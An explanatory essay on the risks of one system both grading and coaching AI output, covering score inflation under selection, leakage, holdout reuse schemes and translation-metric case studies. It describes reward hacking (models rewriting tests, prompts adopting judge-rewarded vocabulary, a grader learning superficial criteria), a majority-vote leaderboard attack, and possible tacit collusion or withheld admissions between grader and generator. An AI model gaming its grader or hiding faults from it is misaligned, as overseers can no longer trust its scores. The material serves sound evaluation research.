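# Risks when the same system both grades an AI's work and coaches it

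## What it means for one system to grade and coach

Large language models write far more text and computer code than people have time to check, so developers hand much of the checking to other models, or to the same model under different instructions. The checking model gives a score or a verdict. Very often it also steers the work by picking the best of several drafts, commenting on a draft so that the next one is better, or supplying the reward in training. A teacher who helps a pupil with an essay and then marks it is in the same position. The help may well improve the essay, but it makes it harder for an outsider who sees only the mark to know how good the essay is.

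### A worked example and the basic terms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a service with this structure. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) show developers how it works. One Claude model writes a one-page business brief on the economics of fast electric-car chargers, and a second copy of the model checks it against a rubric, a written list of criteria that the writer does not receive. The checker opens every web page the brief cites, looks for the quoted words, and decides whether the brief covers seven topics adequately. In the published run, the first draft covered five. It gave no figure for demand charges (the fees a utility levies on peak power use), and it cited a news article for a charging company's loss when the rubric required a regulatory filing. The second draft cited a press release that the company had filed with the regulator, which the checker also rejected.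 The third draft passed on all seven topics and all six citations, about thirteen minutes after the start.

The writer here is the generator, the AI system whose work someone wants to judge. The checker is the grader because it issues the verdict, and also the coach because its explanation goes back to the writer and steers the next draft. A grader can be a model, a test suite, a proof checker or a person.

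Nobody in the example measured the brief in any other way. To do so would take an anchor: an independent check of true quality that neither the generator nor the grader sees or is tuned on. An energy economist who had never read the rubric, and who read the first and last versions without knowing which was which, would serve. The score–truth gap is then the grader's score minus the quality shown by the anchor, on the same scale:

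gap = S − Q

Suppose the grader gives the first draft 60 out of 100 and the last one 100, while the economist gives them 55 and 70. The economist's score has risen by 15 points and the grader's by 40, so the gap between them has grown from 5 to 30. The coaching improved the draft but made the grader's score a less accurate measure of its quality. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define a "proxy gap" that is nearly the same quantity with the sign reversed. Their formula uses the true objective, which nobody can observe. An anchor only measures that objective, and a careless economist would measure it poorly.

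In the published run, one piece of feedback both graded the brief and coached the writer. The checker noted that the brief had no figure for demand charges and mentioned in passing that a footnote in one source gave $20 per kilowatt. The next draft included that figure. This is an example of leakage, in which information about the answer, the test or the grader's preferences reaches the generator through feedback or shared training data. The figure improved the brief, but a pass on that item no longer shows whether the writer could have found it unaided.

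### Forms of coaching, from the briefest to the most lasting

Choosing among drafts has the shortest-lasting effect. In best-of-n, the generator produces n drafts and the developer keeps the one the grader scores highest. The generator receives no feedback, and nothing carries over to the next task. More elaborate versions use the grader to guide a search, scoring unfinished drafts and extending only the promising ones. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes such a search, in which the model that writes the steps of an argument can also score them for qualities such as persuasiveness and coherence. Selection counts as coaching, even though the generator learns nothing from it, because the grader's scores determine which draft the reader gets. If the same grader then reports a score, that score is for a draft chosen using the grader's own scores.

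In a critique-then-revise loop, the coach comments and the generator rewrites, sometimes for many rounds. The comments stay in the generator's context (the text it can read while it works) until the session ends. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the charger-brief service, gives a default of three rounds and a maximum of twenty. Google's report-writing agent in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (2025) combines this loop with many parallel drafts. A judge model scores each variant of an answer for helpfulness and comprehensiveness and writes a critique, the agent revises each variant, and a last step merges them. Coaches also differ in how much they prescribe. The model trained in *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a score, a reason for it and a specific edit, and then writes the improved answer itself, which leaves little difference between the coach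 and the generator.

Tutoring-style hints are meant to help the learner do better next time, not just to improve the current draft. The tutor usually knows the answer and tries to guide the learner towards it without giving it away. *PsyScore* (2026) combines the scoring of student essays with this kind of feedback. Its evaluation tests the feedback by having a model play the student and make only the changes the feedback suggests or implies. A human student may remember a hint when writing the next essay, but a language model loses it at the end of the session unless somebody stores it. Developers have begun to do so. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a process that reviews past sessions and writes recurring mistakes and team preferences into a memory for later ones.

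Training on the score has the most lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its later output. In reinforcement learning, the generator attempts many tasks, the grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Written comments can also be used in this training. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses critiques to guide rewrites of failed answers and trains the model with both this feedback and numerical rewards.

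Training against a model's verdicts is no longer unusual. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from large Chinese developers, among the systems that use rubric-like criteria somewhere in their training or data pipelines. It adds that the developers document the practice only in part. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the system that combines the roles most closely. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, the network being trained also serves as its own reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

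### Four senses of "the same system"

"The model graded its own work" can describe quite different arrangements, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the narrowest sense, "the same system" means the same conversation, where a model finishes a draft and then judges it with the whole history of producing it still in context. In a March 2026 account of building applications with teams of AI agents, an Anthropic engineer reported that models in this position confidently praise work that a human observer finds mediocre, especially in matters of taste such as design. The evidence that reviewing in a fresh session helps is weaker than the popularity of this remedy suggests. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) planted errors in synthetic documents and found that a second review in a fresh session beat a second review in the old one, but wider advantages that appeared in one run did not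 hold up across runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used the same data to compare a fresh-session review with one in the original conversation. They scored 28.6% and 27.1% respectively on F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The same model can also fill both roles in separate sessions, as in the charger brief, so that the checker has not seen the writer's reasoning. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) tested this on software with planted faults. A fresh-context verifier detected 11 faults more often than the builder's own tests, one less often, and 34 equally often. The builder's finished programs had passed every hidden test in the main trials, so the comparison covers only faults the researchers planted. Nowicki and Bhat recommend the arrangement but warn that a grader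 with a loosely worded rubric will approve everything by default.

The next case is related models, which belong to the same family or learned from a common teacher or overlapping data. A checker from another company can be independent and still be weaker. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the verifier from another provider did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none, though one comparison is weak evidence. Models can also be related through their training data, which is harder to see. In the CriticGen project, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the feedback from which the new model learned, and later judged whether that model's rewrites were improvements. Du and colleagues kept only training examples on which models from two other companies agreed with GPT-5's score, which removes some of GPT-5's quirks but leaves those that all three share.

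Finally, the grader and the coach may be different models that rely on the same signal or are used by the same organization. In an experiment in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), the same rubric is used to generate feedback on an answer and to score the revision. The reviser receives the feedback but never sees the rubric. Dietz describes in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* how this overlap can spread through a field when builders put a leaderboard's judge inside their own systems.

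Accountants have worried for much longer about the same firm advising a client and auditing it, and they call the danger the self-review threat. *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), defines it as the threat that a firm will not properly evaluate earlier judgments or work by its own people when its audit relies on them. The threat can arise even when the adviser and the auditor are different people, and giving advice can be enough to create it.

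### Why developers combine the roles

The most obvious reason to have one system both grade and coach is to save money. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call human annotation of long research reports prohibitively expensive in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, and DeepSeek reports that its combined writer and judge performed well with a minimal set of human labels. Anthropic markets its grade-and-revise service as a way to avoid having a person review each attempt. In the company's own tests, the service raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

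The better argument is that whoever finds a fault is well placed to say how to fix it. A writer who gets only a score of 60 knows that something is wrong but not what. Du and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their model's training. The model improved 73.5% of answers when trained with scores, reasons and suggested edits, but only 60.5% without the reasons and 61.6% without the suggestions. GPT-5 judged the improvements here too, so the percentages deserve less trust than the comparison between them.

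A model may be able to correct work it got wrong the first time because checking a solution can be easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from this idea and splits checking into two steps, proposing possible errors and then deciding whether each is real. With the same open model throughout, judging whole solutions scored 0.68 and judging specific alleged errors scored 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong. A reviser also needs specific alleged errors to work on, so here good grading and good coaching have the same requirement. *VeriHarness* (2026) adds other ways to give a checker an advantage without changing its weights. Comparing several drafts exposes disagreements that a single attempt would not. A targeted search can find evidence that all the drafts missed, and the checker can use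 a stored list of past failures to decide where to look.

Zhu and colleagues train one model to both write research reports and grade them, arguing that the two jobs draw on the same understanding of questions and evidence. They observe that models that write better also tend to grade better, but this correlation across models does not show that practice at one job helps with the other. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) reports that training an essay grader on scores alone made it better at marking but worse at giving feedback. Human evaluators preferred the comments of the version before training in 89% of pairs, although differences in length may explain part of this preference.

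According to the review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), models without external feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Almost every new self-critique system it covers bases its critique on an external check, such as running the code or looking up a source. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) likewise found that research agents are unreliable when they revise reports over several rounds.

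### Three separate questions

Claims about coached work tend to confuse three questions that need different measurements: whether the work improves, whether the score still measures the quality of the work, and whether the remaining faults become harder to see.

Someone has to apply an anchor before and after the coaching to learn whether the work improves, and compare the score's rise with the anchor's to learn whether the score still measures quality. Results from Google's report-writing agent show how easily these two questions can be confused. Adding the loop of scores, critiques and rewrites raised its win rate against a rival product from 39.4% to 60.9% on one set of report-writing tasks and from 24.5% to 59.8% on another. The judge was a model calibrated on human ratings, and it assessed helpfulness and comprehensiveness, the same two qualities the coach scored. On three sets of questions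 with known answers, the same change raised correctness by about 1 to 4 points. The work improved on every set, but the difference between the two kinds of gain doesn't measure inflation, because the tasks differ, a win rate is not an accuracy rate, and a loop that makes reports fuller may do little to improve a short factual answer. Only an anchor applied to the reports themselves could show how much of the large gain a reader would notice.

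Faults that the coach cannot find need to be counted separately, because its grade does not reflect them. Suppose a draft has ten faults and the coach can find six. A revision that fixes all six still leaves four, but the coach now grades the draft as clean. The reader gets a better draft but no warning about the remaining faults. The Anthropic engineer's account fits this pattern. A team of three agents (a planner, a builder, and an evaluator that tried out the running program after each stage) produced a working game, while an agent working alone did not. Yet bugs remained in deeply nested features that the evaluator had not tested thoroughly. The engineer also regularly preferred a middle version of a design to the last one, although scores generally rose from round to round.

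Under stronger pressure, the generator may start to produce the faults that its grader misses. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better. It can range from padding an answer because the grader scores longer answers higher to rewriting the tests that a program has to pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats it as a persistent failure of models that can run code and edit files. Reward hacking requires no intent, because training makes whatever scored well more common, regardless of why it scored well. The grader can do it too. Zhu and colleagues froze their report writer and went on training only the grader, which was rewarded when repeated reports agreed with one another. The grader learned to set superficial criteria that led to uniform text, and the share of valid citations fell sharply.

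## Theory: how coaching distorts a grade

A grade can become a less accurate measure of quality even when the generator never changes, because somebody keeps the highest-scoring draft. The effect requires neither bad faith nor a clever model, and a short calculation gives its size.

### Picking the highest score

Write the grader's score for a draft as

S = Q + E

where Q is the draft's true quality and E is the grader's error. Suppose that both vary from draft to draft along a bell curve, that they are independent of each other, and that each averages zero. The grader is then unbiased, because a draft taken at random has an average error of zero. The draft with the highest score is a different matter. It may have come top because it is good or because the grader overrated it, and usually both are true. The share of a high score that is error depends only on how widely the two quantities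 vary:

share of error = σ_E² ÷ (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

Here σ_Q and σ_E are the standard deviations of quality and error. If they are equal, half of the winner's score is error.

If true quality and grading error are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the scores of 16 drafts have a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41). The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 2.50 above the mean. About 1.25 of that is true quality and the other 1.25 is error. A random draft's error averages zero, so picking the highest score inflates the grade by as much as it improves the draft.

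Selection has still done its job. The reader gets a draft 1.25 better than an average one, and even a perfect grader would have found only 1.77. More drafts raise quality and the gap together, at a steeply rising cost:

| Drafts | Winner's score | True quality | Score from a second grader (errors correlated 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
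| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.44 |

A more accurate grader picks better drafts and overrates them less. If the standard deviation of its errors falls from 1 to 0.5, the highest-graded of 16 drafts has a true quality of about 1.58, and the gap between its grade and its true quality shrinks to about 0.39.

One remedy is to have a different grader score the winner. If the new grader's errors are independent of the first one's, it will report 1.25 on average, which is correct. If its errors are just as large but correlate 0.5 with the first grader's, it will report about 1.87, which removes only half of the inflation. If the correlation is 1, it will also report 2.50. Running the same model again in a new session may come close to that last case. A new session removes the part of the error that varies from one grading to the next, but a model that overrates a draft because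 of the draft's tone will probably overrate it again. How strongly the errors of different models correlate in practice has to be measured.

Win rates have the same weakness. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that when the same score is used to pick the best of n drafts and to compare it with an ordinary draft, the picked draft wins at most n/(n+1) of the time. For 16 drafts the limit is 94%. A grader that gave every draft a random number would also reach 94%, so a high win rate from the grader that picked the draft is no evidence of quality.

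The same researchers corrected a formula that many papers use to measure how hard a developer has selected. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the selected drafts differ, as a population, from what the generator ordinarily writes. For best-of-n,

divergence ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

with natural logarithms, which gives about 1.84 for 16 drafts. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper limit, and sometimes a very loose one. Their example is a generator with two possible answers, each equally likely. Selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however many drafts the developer buys. The formula meanwhile grows without end. It is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same draft twice, as with long essays.

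### Which errors do harm

The bell-curve model makes selection look safer than it is, because in that model more drafts always mean better work. Whether this holds for a real grader depends on where its errors lie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) starts with the harmless case, in which a grader gives every draft 10 points too many. This grader still ranks the drafts correctly, so best-of-n picks the same draft that a perfect grader would. The published score is 10 points too high however many drafts there are.

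Selecting drafts by score can go wrong when the grader's errors favour some drafts over others. Wahi illustrates this with a generator that has only five possible outputs, so the results can be calculated exactly. The best output has a true quality of 0.90 and appears 16% of the time. Two rarer outputs have true qualities of 0.40 and 0.10, but the grader scores them even higher, at 0.92 and 1.00. A single draft has an average quality of 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight drafts raises this to 0.68, because the choice is mostly the best output. With 100 drafts, average quality falls to 0.29, worse than with no selection, although the average score rises to 0.95. With 4,096 drafts, the developer almost always receives the output with a true quality of 0.10.

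That last output appears once in 200 drafts. Someone who validated the grader on 100 ordinary drafts would have a 61% chance of never seeing it. A grader can therefore agree well with experts on typical work and still be unreliable under heavy selection, because heavy selection picks out the cases that the validation missed.

Wahi mainly compares three uses of a grader's scores: retraining the generator's weights, selecting among its drafts, and rewriting its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every task. Retraining can change behaviour the most, but the harm from the other two methods depends heavily on which outputs the grader misjudges. In the five-output example, Wahi uses a simple mathematical stand-in for each method. When the grader's errors are in the rare outputs, the stand-in for retraining reaches a true quality of 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The stand-in for prompt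 rewriting ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on a single output. When Wahi moves the largest error to the most common output, however, prompt rewriting ends at a true quality of 0.04 with a grader's score of 0.87. Selection now does harm from the start, and choosing between just two drafts lowers average quality from 0.31 to about 0.18.

These stand-ins don't measure how often real systems fail, but they do refute the idea that small changes are safe. Wahi gives an even simpler counterexample, in which all three possible outputs are worthless and the grader wrongly gives full marks to one of them. The gap reaches 0.40 under a method that barely moves the generator (a divergence of 0.013) but moves it towards the overrated output. Another method moves the generator much further (0.280) but away from that output, and the gap never exceeds its starting value of 0.33.

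Distance can still limit the damage. If the grader's errors all lie within a range of width M, then

change in the gap ≤ M × √(divergence ÷ 2)

Combining this with the best-of-n formula limits the change to at most 31% of M for two drafts, 56% for four and 96% for sixteen. The change can never exceed M anyway, so the bound is almost uninformative by sixteen drafts. Wahi also warns against applying the bound to prompts by counting edited words, because one added line can change a model's behaviour completely while a long addition may do very little.

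People can read prompts, so a reviewer may spot a copied answer or an instruction to flatter the grader. In a production system that Wahi describes, a rewritten prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Developers also chain the three methods. A prompt can make a trick more common, selection then favours the drafts that use it, and training on those drafts makes it permanent.

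### Repeated feedback from one test

A developer who tests a system, changes it and tests it again on the same questions is also selecting among versions, though less visibly. The questions are a sample of everything users might ask, and some versions will happen to do better on this sample than on the rest. The developer learns a little from each result about which versions those are.

The harm this can do depends on how much the results reveal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a counting argument. Ten pass/fail verdicts have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, so a developer who follows any fixed plan for responding to them can end up with at most 1,024 different systems. The final system's score can be no luckier than the luckiest score among those 1,024.

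Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn this idea into a general bound:

bias ≤ σ√(2I)

The bias is the average amount by which the reported score exceeds what the chosen system would get on new questions of the same kind. σ measures how much a fixed system's score varies between samples of questions. I is the mutual information between the choice of system and this chance variation, or roughly how much the choice depended on luck. If a developer commits to one version before seeing any results, I = 0 and the bias is zero.

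For questions marked right or wrong, σ is at most 0.5 per question. Averaging over 400 questions divides this by √400, giving at most 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Ten pass/fail verdicts carry at most ten bits of information. The formula measures information in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats, so I is at most 6.93. The limit is therefore 2.5 × √(2 × 6.93), or about 9 percentage points.

A developer who wanted to cheat could inflate a test score by adapting an attack that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use against competition leaderboards. The developer submits ten lists of random answers to 400 yes/no questions and learns whether each list got at least half of them right. The developer then reverses every answer on the lists that failed and takes a majority vote of all ten lists on each question. The combined list will score about 55% on this test and 50% on any other.

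Because the formula takes a square root, four times as many verdicts only double the limit, and a test four times as long halves it. More detailed feedback also raises the limit. If the developer sees the exact score each time, ten results can carry about 86 bits, which raises the limit from 9 points to 27.

A written critique makes the bound useless. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so a critique of 250 words may hold some 1,500 bits. The formula then allows a score to be inflated by about 114 points on a 100-point test. Most of those bits probably have nothing to do with luck in the choice of questions and shouldn't count towards I. But nobody knows how to separate them from the bits that should, so a guarantee has to assume the worst case, in which they all count. That case is plausible because a helpful comment often names the missing fact, as the checker did with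 the demand charge in Anthropic's example. Wahi notes that expected answers and detailed critiques can end up in a system's prompt almost word for word.

Real inflation is often much smaller than the upper limit. Russo and Zou simulate an analyst choosing among 1,000 candidates, only one of which is truly better than the rest. As that candidate's advantage grows, the analyst's choice of it depends less on luck in the sample, and the bias falls. Coached scores should therefore be most misleading when the versions are nearly equal, which is also when developers rely on them most to decide.

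The bound has a more serious limitation for AI graders. Russo and Zou count as noise only what would change if somebody collected the data again. A grader that prefers confident wording will still prefer it on the next 400 questions, so that preference is not noise in their sense. The score–truth gap has two parts:

gap = (score on these questions − average score on fresh questions) + (average score on fresh questions − true quality)

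The bound covers only the first bracket, and the grader's systematic errors are all in the second. The two parts need different checks. Using the old grader to mark new questions will expose a system that has memorised the test, but not one that has learned to exploit the grader's errors. Detecting that requires a new grader that doesn't share those errors, which would still miss memorisation if it marked only the old questions. An anchor therefore has to be independent of both the old questions and the old grader's errors.

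### Rationing the feedback

Writing a new test for every version would remove the first kind of error, but good test questions are expensive. Dwork and colleagues offer a way to reuse one set many times, which they call Thresholdout. The developer has practice data and may do anything with it. The test owner keeps a second set, the holdout, behind a program that works like this:

1. The developer submits a system, and the program computes its average score on both sets.
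2. If the two scores are within a threshold of each other, say 4 points, the program returns the practice score. The developer already had that number and learns only that the holdout agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with a small random amount added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget is exhausted, the program stops answering.

The threshold is also partly random, so that nobody can work out the holdout score by making a series of slightly different submissions. The owner can choose in advance how accurate the answers must be and how small a risk of failure to accept, and the theorem gives the size of holdout needed. That size grows with only the logarithm of the number of submissions, but with roughly the square root of the budget. Confirming honest progress therefore uses up very little of the holdout compared with telling developers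 how much they have overestimated their progress.

In their demonstration, Dwork and colleagues gave an imaginary analyst 10,000 practice records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin toss, so no rule could predict the labels more than half the time. The analyst kept measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a rule. The rule appeared to be over 63% accurate on both the practice and holdout data, but its accuracy on fresh data was 50%. With Thresholdout, the false result disappeared, and the analyst could still find a good rule when the researchers planted 20 measurements that really were related to the label. These runs used looser settings than the theorem requires, so getting its guarantee would take more data.

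Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits public rankings. The board shows a new score only when an entry beats the team's best by more than a set margin. Suppose the best score so far is 80 and the margin is one point. If the next entry scores 82.3, the board shows 82. If it scores 80.6 or 74, the board still shows 80, so the team can't tell how close a failed entry came. Each new score shown is at least a point higher than the last, so there can be only about a hundred of them, however many entries the team submits.

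With k entries and n test items, the error of the Ladder's displayed score is at worst of the order of (log k ÷ n)^(1/3). Under the majority-vote attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows in proportion to √k. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 therefore multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten, but the Ladder's worst-case error by only about 1.26. However, the Ladder gives an accurate score only for the best entry and no useful information about the others. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that needs no preset margin, in which a new entry must beat the previous best by about one standard error of the difference between them.

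They replayed 1,785 entries from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts such competitions, and got rankings very close to the originals. This shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest competition, but not that it helps, since there was hardly any overfitting in that contest to prevent. The protection also assumes that each competitor has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant has. A developer who runs many AI agents in parallel against the same grader, and pools what they learn, is in much the same position as a competitor with many accounts.

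Neither scheme corrects the grader's systematic errors. An entry that exploits a judge's bias toward confident prose will clear the Ladder's margin, and the leaderboard will record it as progress. Both schemes also work by withholding the information that makes a coach useful. A developer could reasonably let one grader comment freely during development and release scores from a second, differently built grader only through the Ladder.

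### Graders with interests of their own

In all of these models the grader simply makes mistakes. Economists have also studied cases where the person checking the work has something to gain from the result. In the standard model, from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), an owner hires a supervisor to report on an agent, and the supervisor and the agent can make a private deal.

In a simple example, a repair costs a contractor either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and only the contractor knows which. The owner needs the repair in either case and so has to offer 100, which leaves the contractor a profit of 40 when the cost is low. If the owner sends an inspector, the inspector finds proof of a low cost half the time that the cost is low, and the owner can then pay 60 instead of 100. An honest inspector therefore saves the owner 40 in one case out of four, or 10 on average.

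The contractor, though, would pay up to 40 to make the proof disappear. To outbid him, the owner has to promise the inspector 40 for producing it, and the whole saving is gone. Secret payments are usually clumsy, however. Suppose a quarter of the money's value is lost along the way, so that the contractor's 40 is worth only 30 to the inspector. A reward of just over 30 is then enough, and the owner saves nearly 10 in one case out of four, or about 2.5 on average. So the inspector is worth 10 if honest, 2.5 if bribery is awkward and nothing if it is easy. (The example assumes that the owner can't get the reward back by cutting the inspector's ordinary wage.)

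The owner has made bribery unprofitable, so no bribe is paid, but the possibility of one has still destroyed most of the inspection's value. Heavier penalties may not help, because if exposure also cost the contractor a fine of 20, he would offer up to 60 for silence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also describe an earlier deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking, so there is no suppressed proof to discover later.

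Some of this applies to AI models. The developer knows less about the work than the generator and the grader do, and would like to rely on the grader's report. Tirole's inspector can hide proof but can't invent it. The same is true of a grader that reports a failing test case or a formal proof, because anyone can run it again. But nobody can tell from a judge model's score of 85 out of 100 whether it matches the judge's actual assessment, and collusion is harder to prevent when the supervisor's reports can't be verified.

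The bribe has no clear counterpart here, because two models that exchange a draft and a score have nothing to offer each other, and separate sessions have no obvious way to hold each other to a promise. But they may not need a deal, because two copies of one model can favour the same kind of answer as a result of having the same weights. In economic terms, this resembles collusion that takes no effort to arrange, the case in which the inspector was worthless. Tirole's solution was to pay the supervisor more than the agent's bribe, which works only if the supervisor responds to rewards. A developer can approximate this in training by rewarding the grader for each fault that somebody else can confirm. Promising a reward to a finished model whose weights no longer change is much more doubtful.

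Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira deal more directly with the double role in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A company's board both advises and monitors the chief executive. It needs his information for both tasks, and he decides how much to share. If he is open, he gets better advice, but the board can also overrule him more easily, which he dislikes. Suppose good advice is worth 4 to him and being overruled takes away 10. He will share what he knows as long as the chance of being overruled is below 40%. If the board monitors so aggressively that the chance is higher, he will tell it less, and both its advice and its monitoring will suffer. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

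This is the best theoretical argument for letting a coach go easy as a grader, or for giving the two jobs to different people. It depends on an agent who foresees the consequences of candour and can withhold information. Within a single session, a language model has no position to protect, and the developer can usually read its drafts, its tool calls and often its written reasoning, which is more access than any board has to a chief executive. Training could still produce the same silence, even in a model that foresees nothing. If a generator tends to lose marks when it admits that it guessed a figure or skipped a check, training will make such admissions rarer. The developer can still read these records, but they will contain less and less that the grader could mark down.

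## Experiments on search guided by a grader

Machine translation is the best field for studying what happens when a grader picks the draft. It has many automatic metrics (programs that score a translation), and ratings from professional translators can be used to check them. For several years, developers have also used these metrics to choose which translation a system outputs.

### Translations chosen by a metric

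Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this on Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model now several generations old. The model wrote 128 candidate translations of each passage, and the researchers used each of more than a dozen metrics to select a winner. Some of these metrics need only the source text. Others compare a translation with a reference, so the researchers used the other candidates as references and selected the candidate with the best average score. They compared the winners with ordinary decoding, in which the model writes a single translation by taking the most likely next word at every step.

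Each metric gave its best score to the translations selected with it, and usually its next best to those selected with related metrics. MetricX, for example, estimates how serious a translation's errors are, so a lower score is better. Its average score was 1.58 for ordinary translations and 0.66 for those selected with it. Translations selected with its reference-free version scored 0.90, and those selected with XCOMET-XXL, from a different family, scored 1.25. A developer who looked only at MetricX would have concluded that selection had more than halved the errors. But on chrF, which counts the letter sequences a translation shares with a human one, the score fell from 57.2 for ordinary translations to 50.3 for those selected with MetricX.

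When human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, however, selection by a single metric did not generally beat ordinary decoding. It did significantly worse in four cases, including selection by MetricX for Chinese into English. In one Chinese sentence from the test, a seller replied that a parcel had not gone out yet and could ship in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent English version that said the seller didn't have the item in stock.

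That version scored low on two other metrics, which suggests combining metrics as a remedy. Kovacs and colleagues ranked all 128 candidates with a group of metrics and kept the one with the best average rank. Averaging partly cancels out errors that the metrics don't share. Human raters scored the best such ensemble clearly higher than ordinary decoding, and it came first in five of the six language pairs.

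Scoring the selected output with a different metric is a weaker remedy. Human raters judged translations selected using the reference-free version of MetricX to be worse than ordinary translations, but six other metrics gave them better scores. The errors of those six metrics were evidently correlated with those of the metric used for selection.

Only one person rated each translation, and earlier studies had found that people did prefer translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the generators have changed. Older systems wrote clumsily, and the metrics were good for picking out the fluent candidate. Newer models are already fluent, so there is less to gain, but using the metrics still lets some errors of meaning through, which does as much harm as before. In their data, choosing by a single metric tended to improve fluency in the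 widely used languages but reduced accuracy in most language pairs.

### Contests with tuned competitors

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual contest, and its organisers can't stop competitors from tuning their systems on the metrics. In 2025 the organisers combined five automatic scores into a provisional ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the ranking might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among drafts. The organisers had included a language-model judge partly to reduce this bias, but then found that some teams had used the same judge as a reward model. Averaging several metrics gave limited protection because the learned metrics' scores are often highly correlated.

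The human ratings came out later that year. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT had led the automatic ranking in every language pair but one. According to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, its developers had trained it on a larger version of one of the contest's metrics and on the judge's method, run with a different model. It had therefore been under more pressure than selection alone applies. In all five of the rows below it ranked first automatically, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

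| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The system ranked first by the automatic ranking could be slightly better than its strongest rival, or it could be useless. The Arabic result is probably due to many systems writing Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that a metric will tend to miss if it doesn't take the requested language into account.

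The tuned system still performed well, winning its category (smaller models with published weights) in 10 language pairs. Training on the metrics may well have improved it, but the contest had no untuned version to compare it with. The inflated scores could also hurt other teams, because the organisers used the automatic ranking to choose which systems human raters would evaluate, usually 18 per language pair. A system that was not selected kept its automatic rank as its official result.

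WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every 2026 submission, apart from obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary ranking from metrics. But many language pairs no longer had a human reference translation. WMT (2026) told competitors in its separate contest for metrics that any references would be machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. A draft selected by one automatic grader could therefore become the reference that other graders use to score translations.

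Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built such a key. Seven models produced about 80,000 candidate translations of 3,277 documents, and a program kept the candidate for each document that ranked best on two reference-free metrics. A language detector flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, in which the detector mistook Indonesian for Malay. The rest were mostly fluent text in a bigger neighbouring language. For example, 51 of the 198 documents that should have been translated into Kazakh came out in Russian.

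Requiring agreement among the top candidates only reduced the number of wrong-language outputs from 154 to 87, because several candidates in the same wrong language can agree with one another. A language detector provided a crude but different kind of check. Subtracting points whenever it detected a language other than the one requested eliminated all the wrong-language outputs and barely lowered the metric's score.

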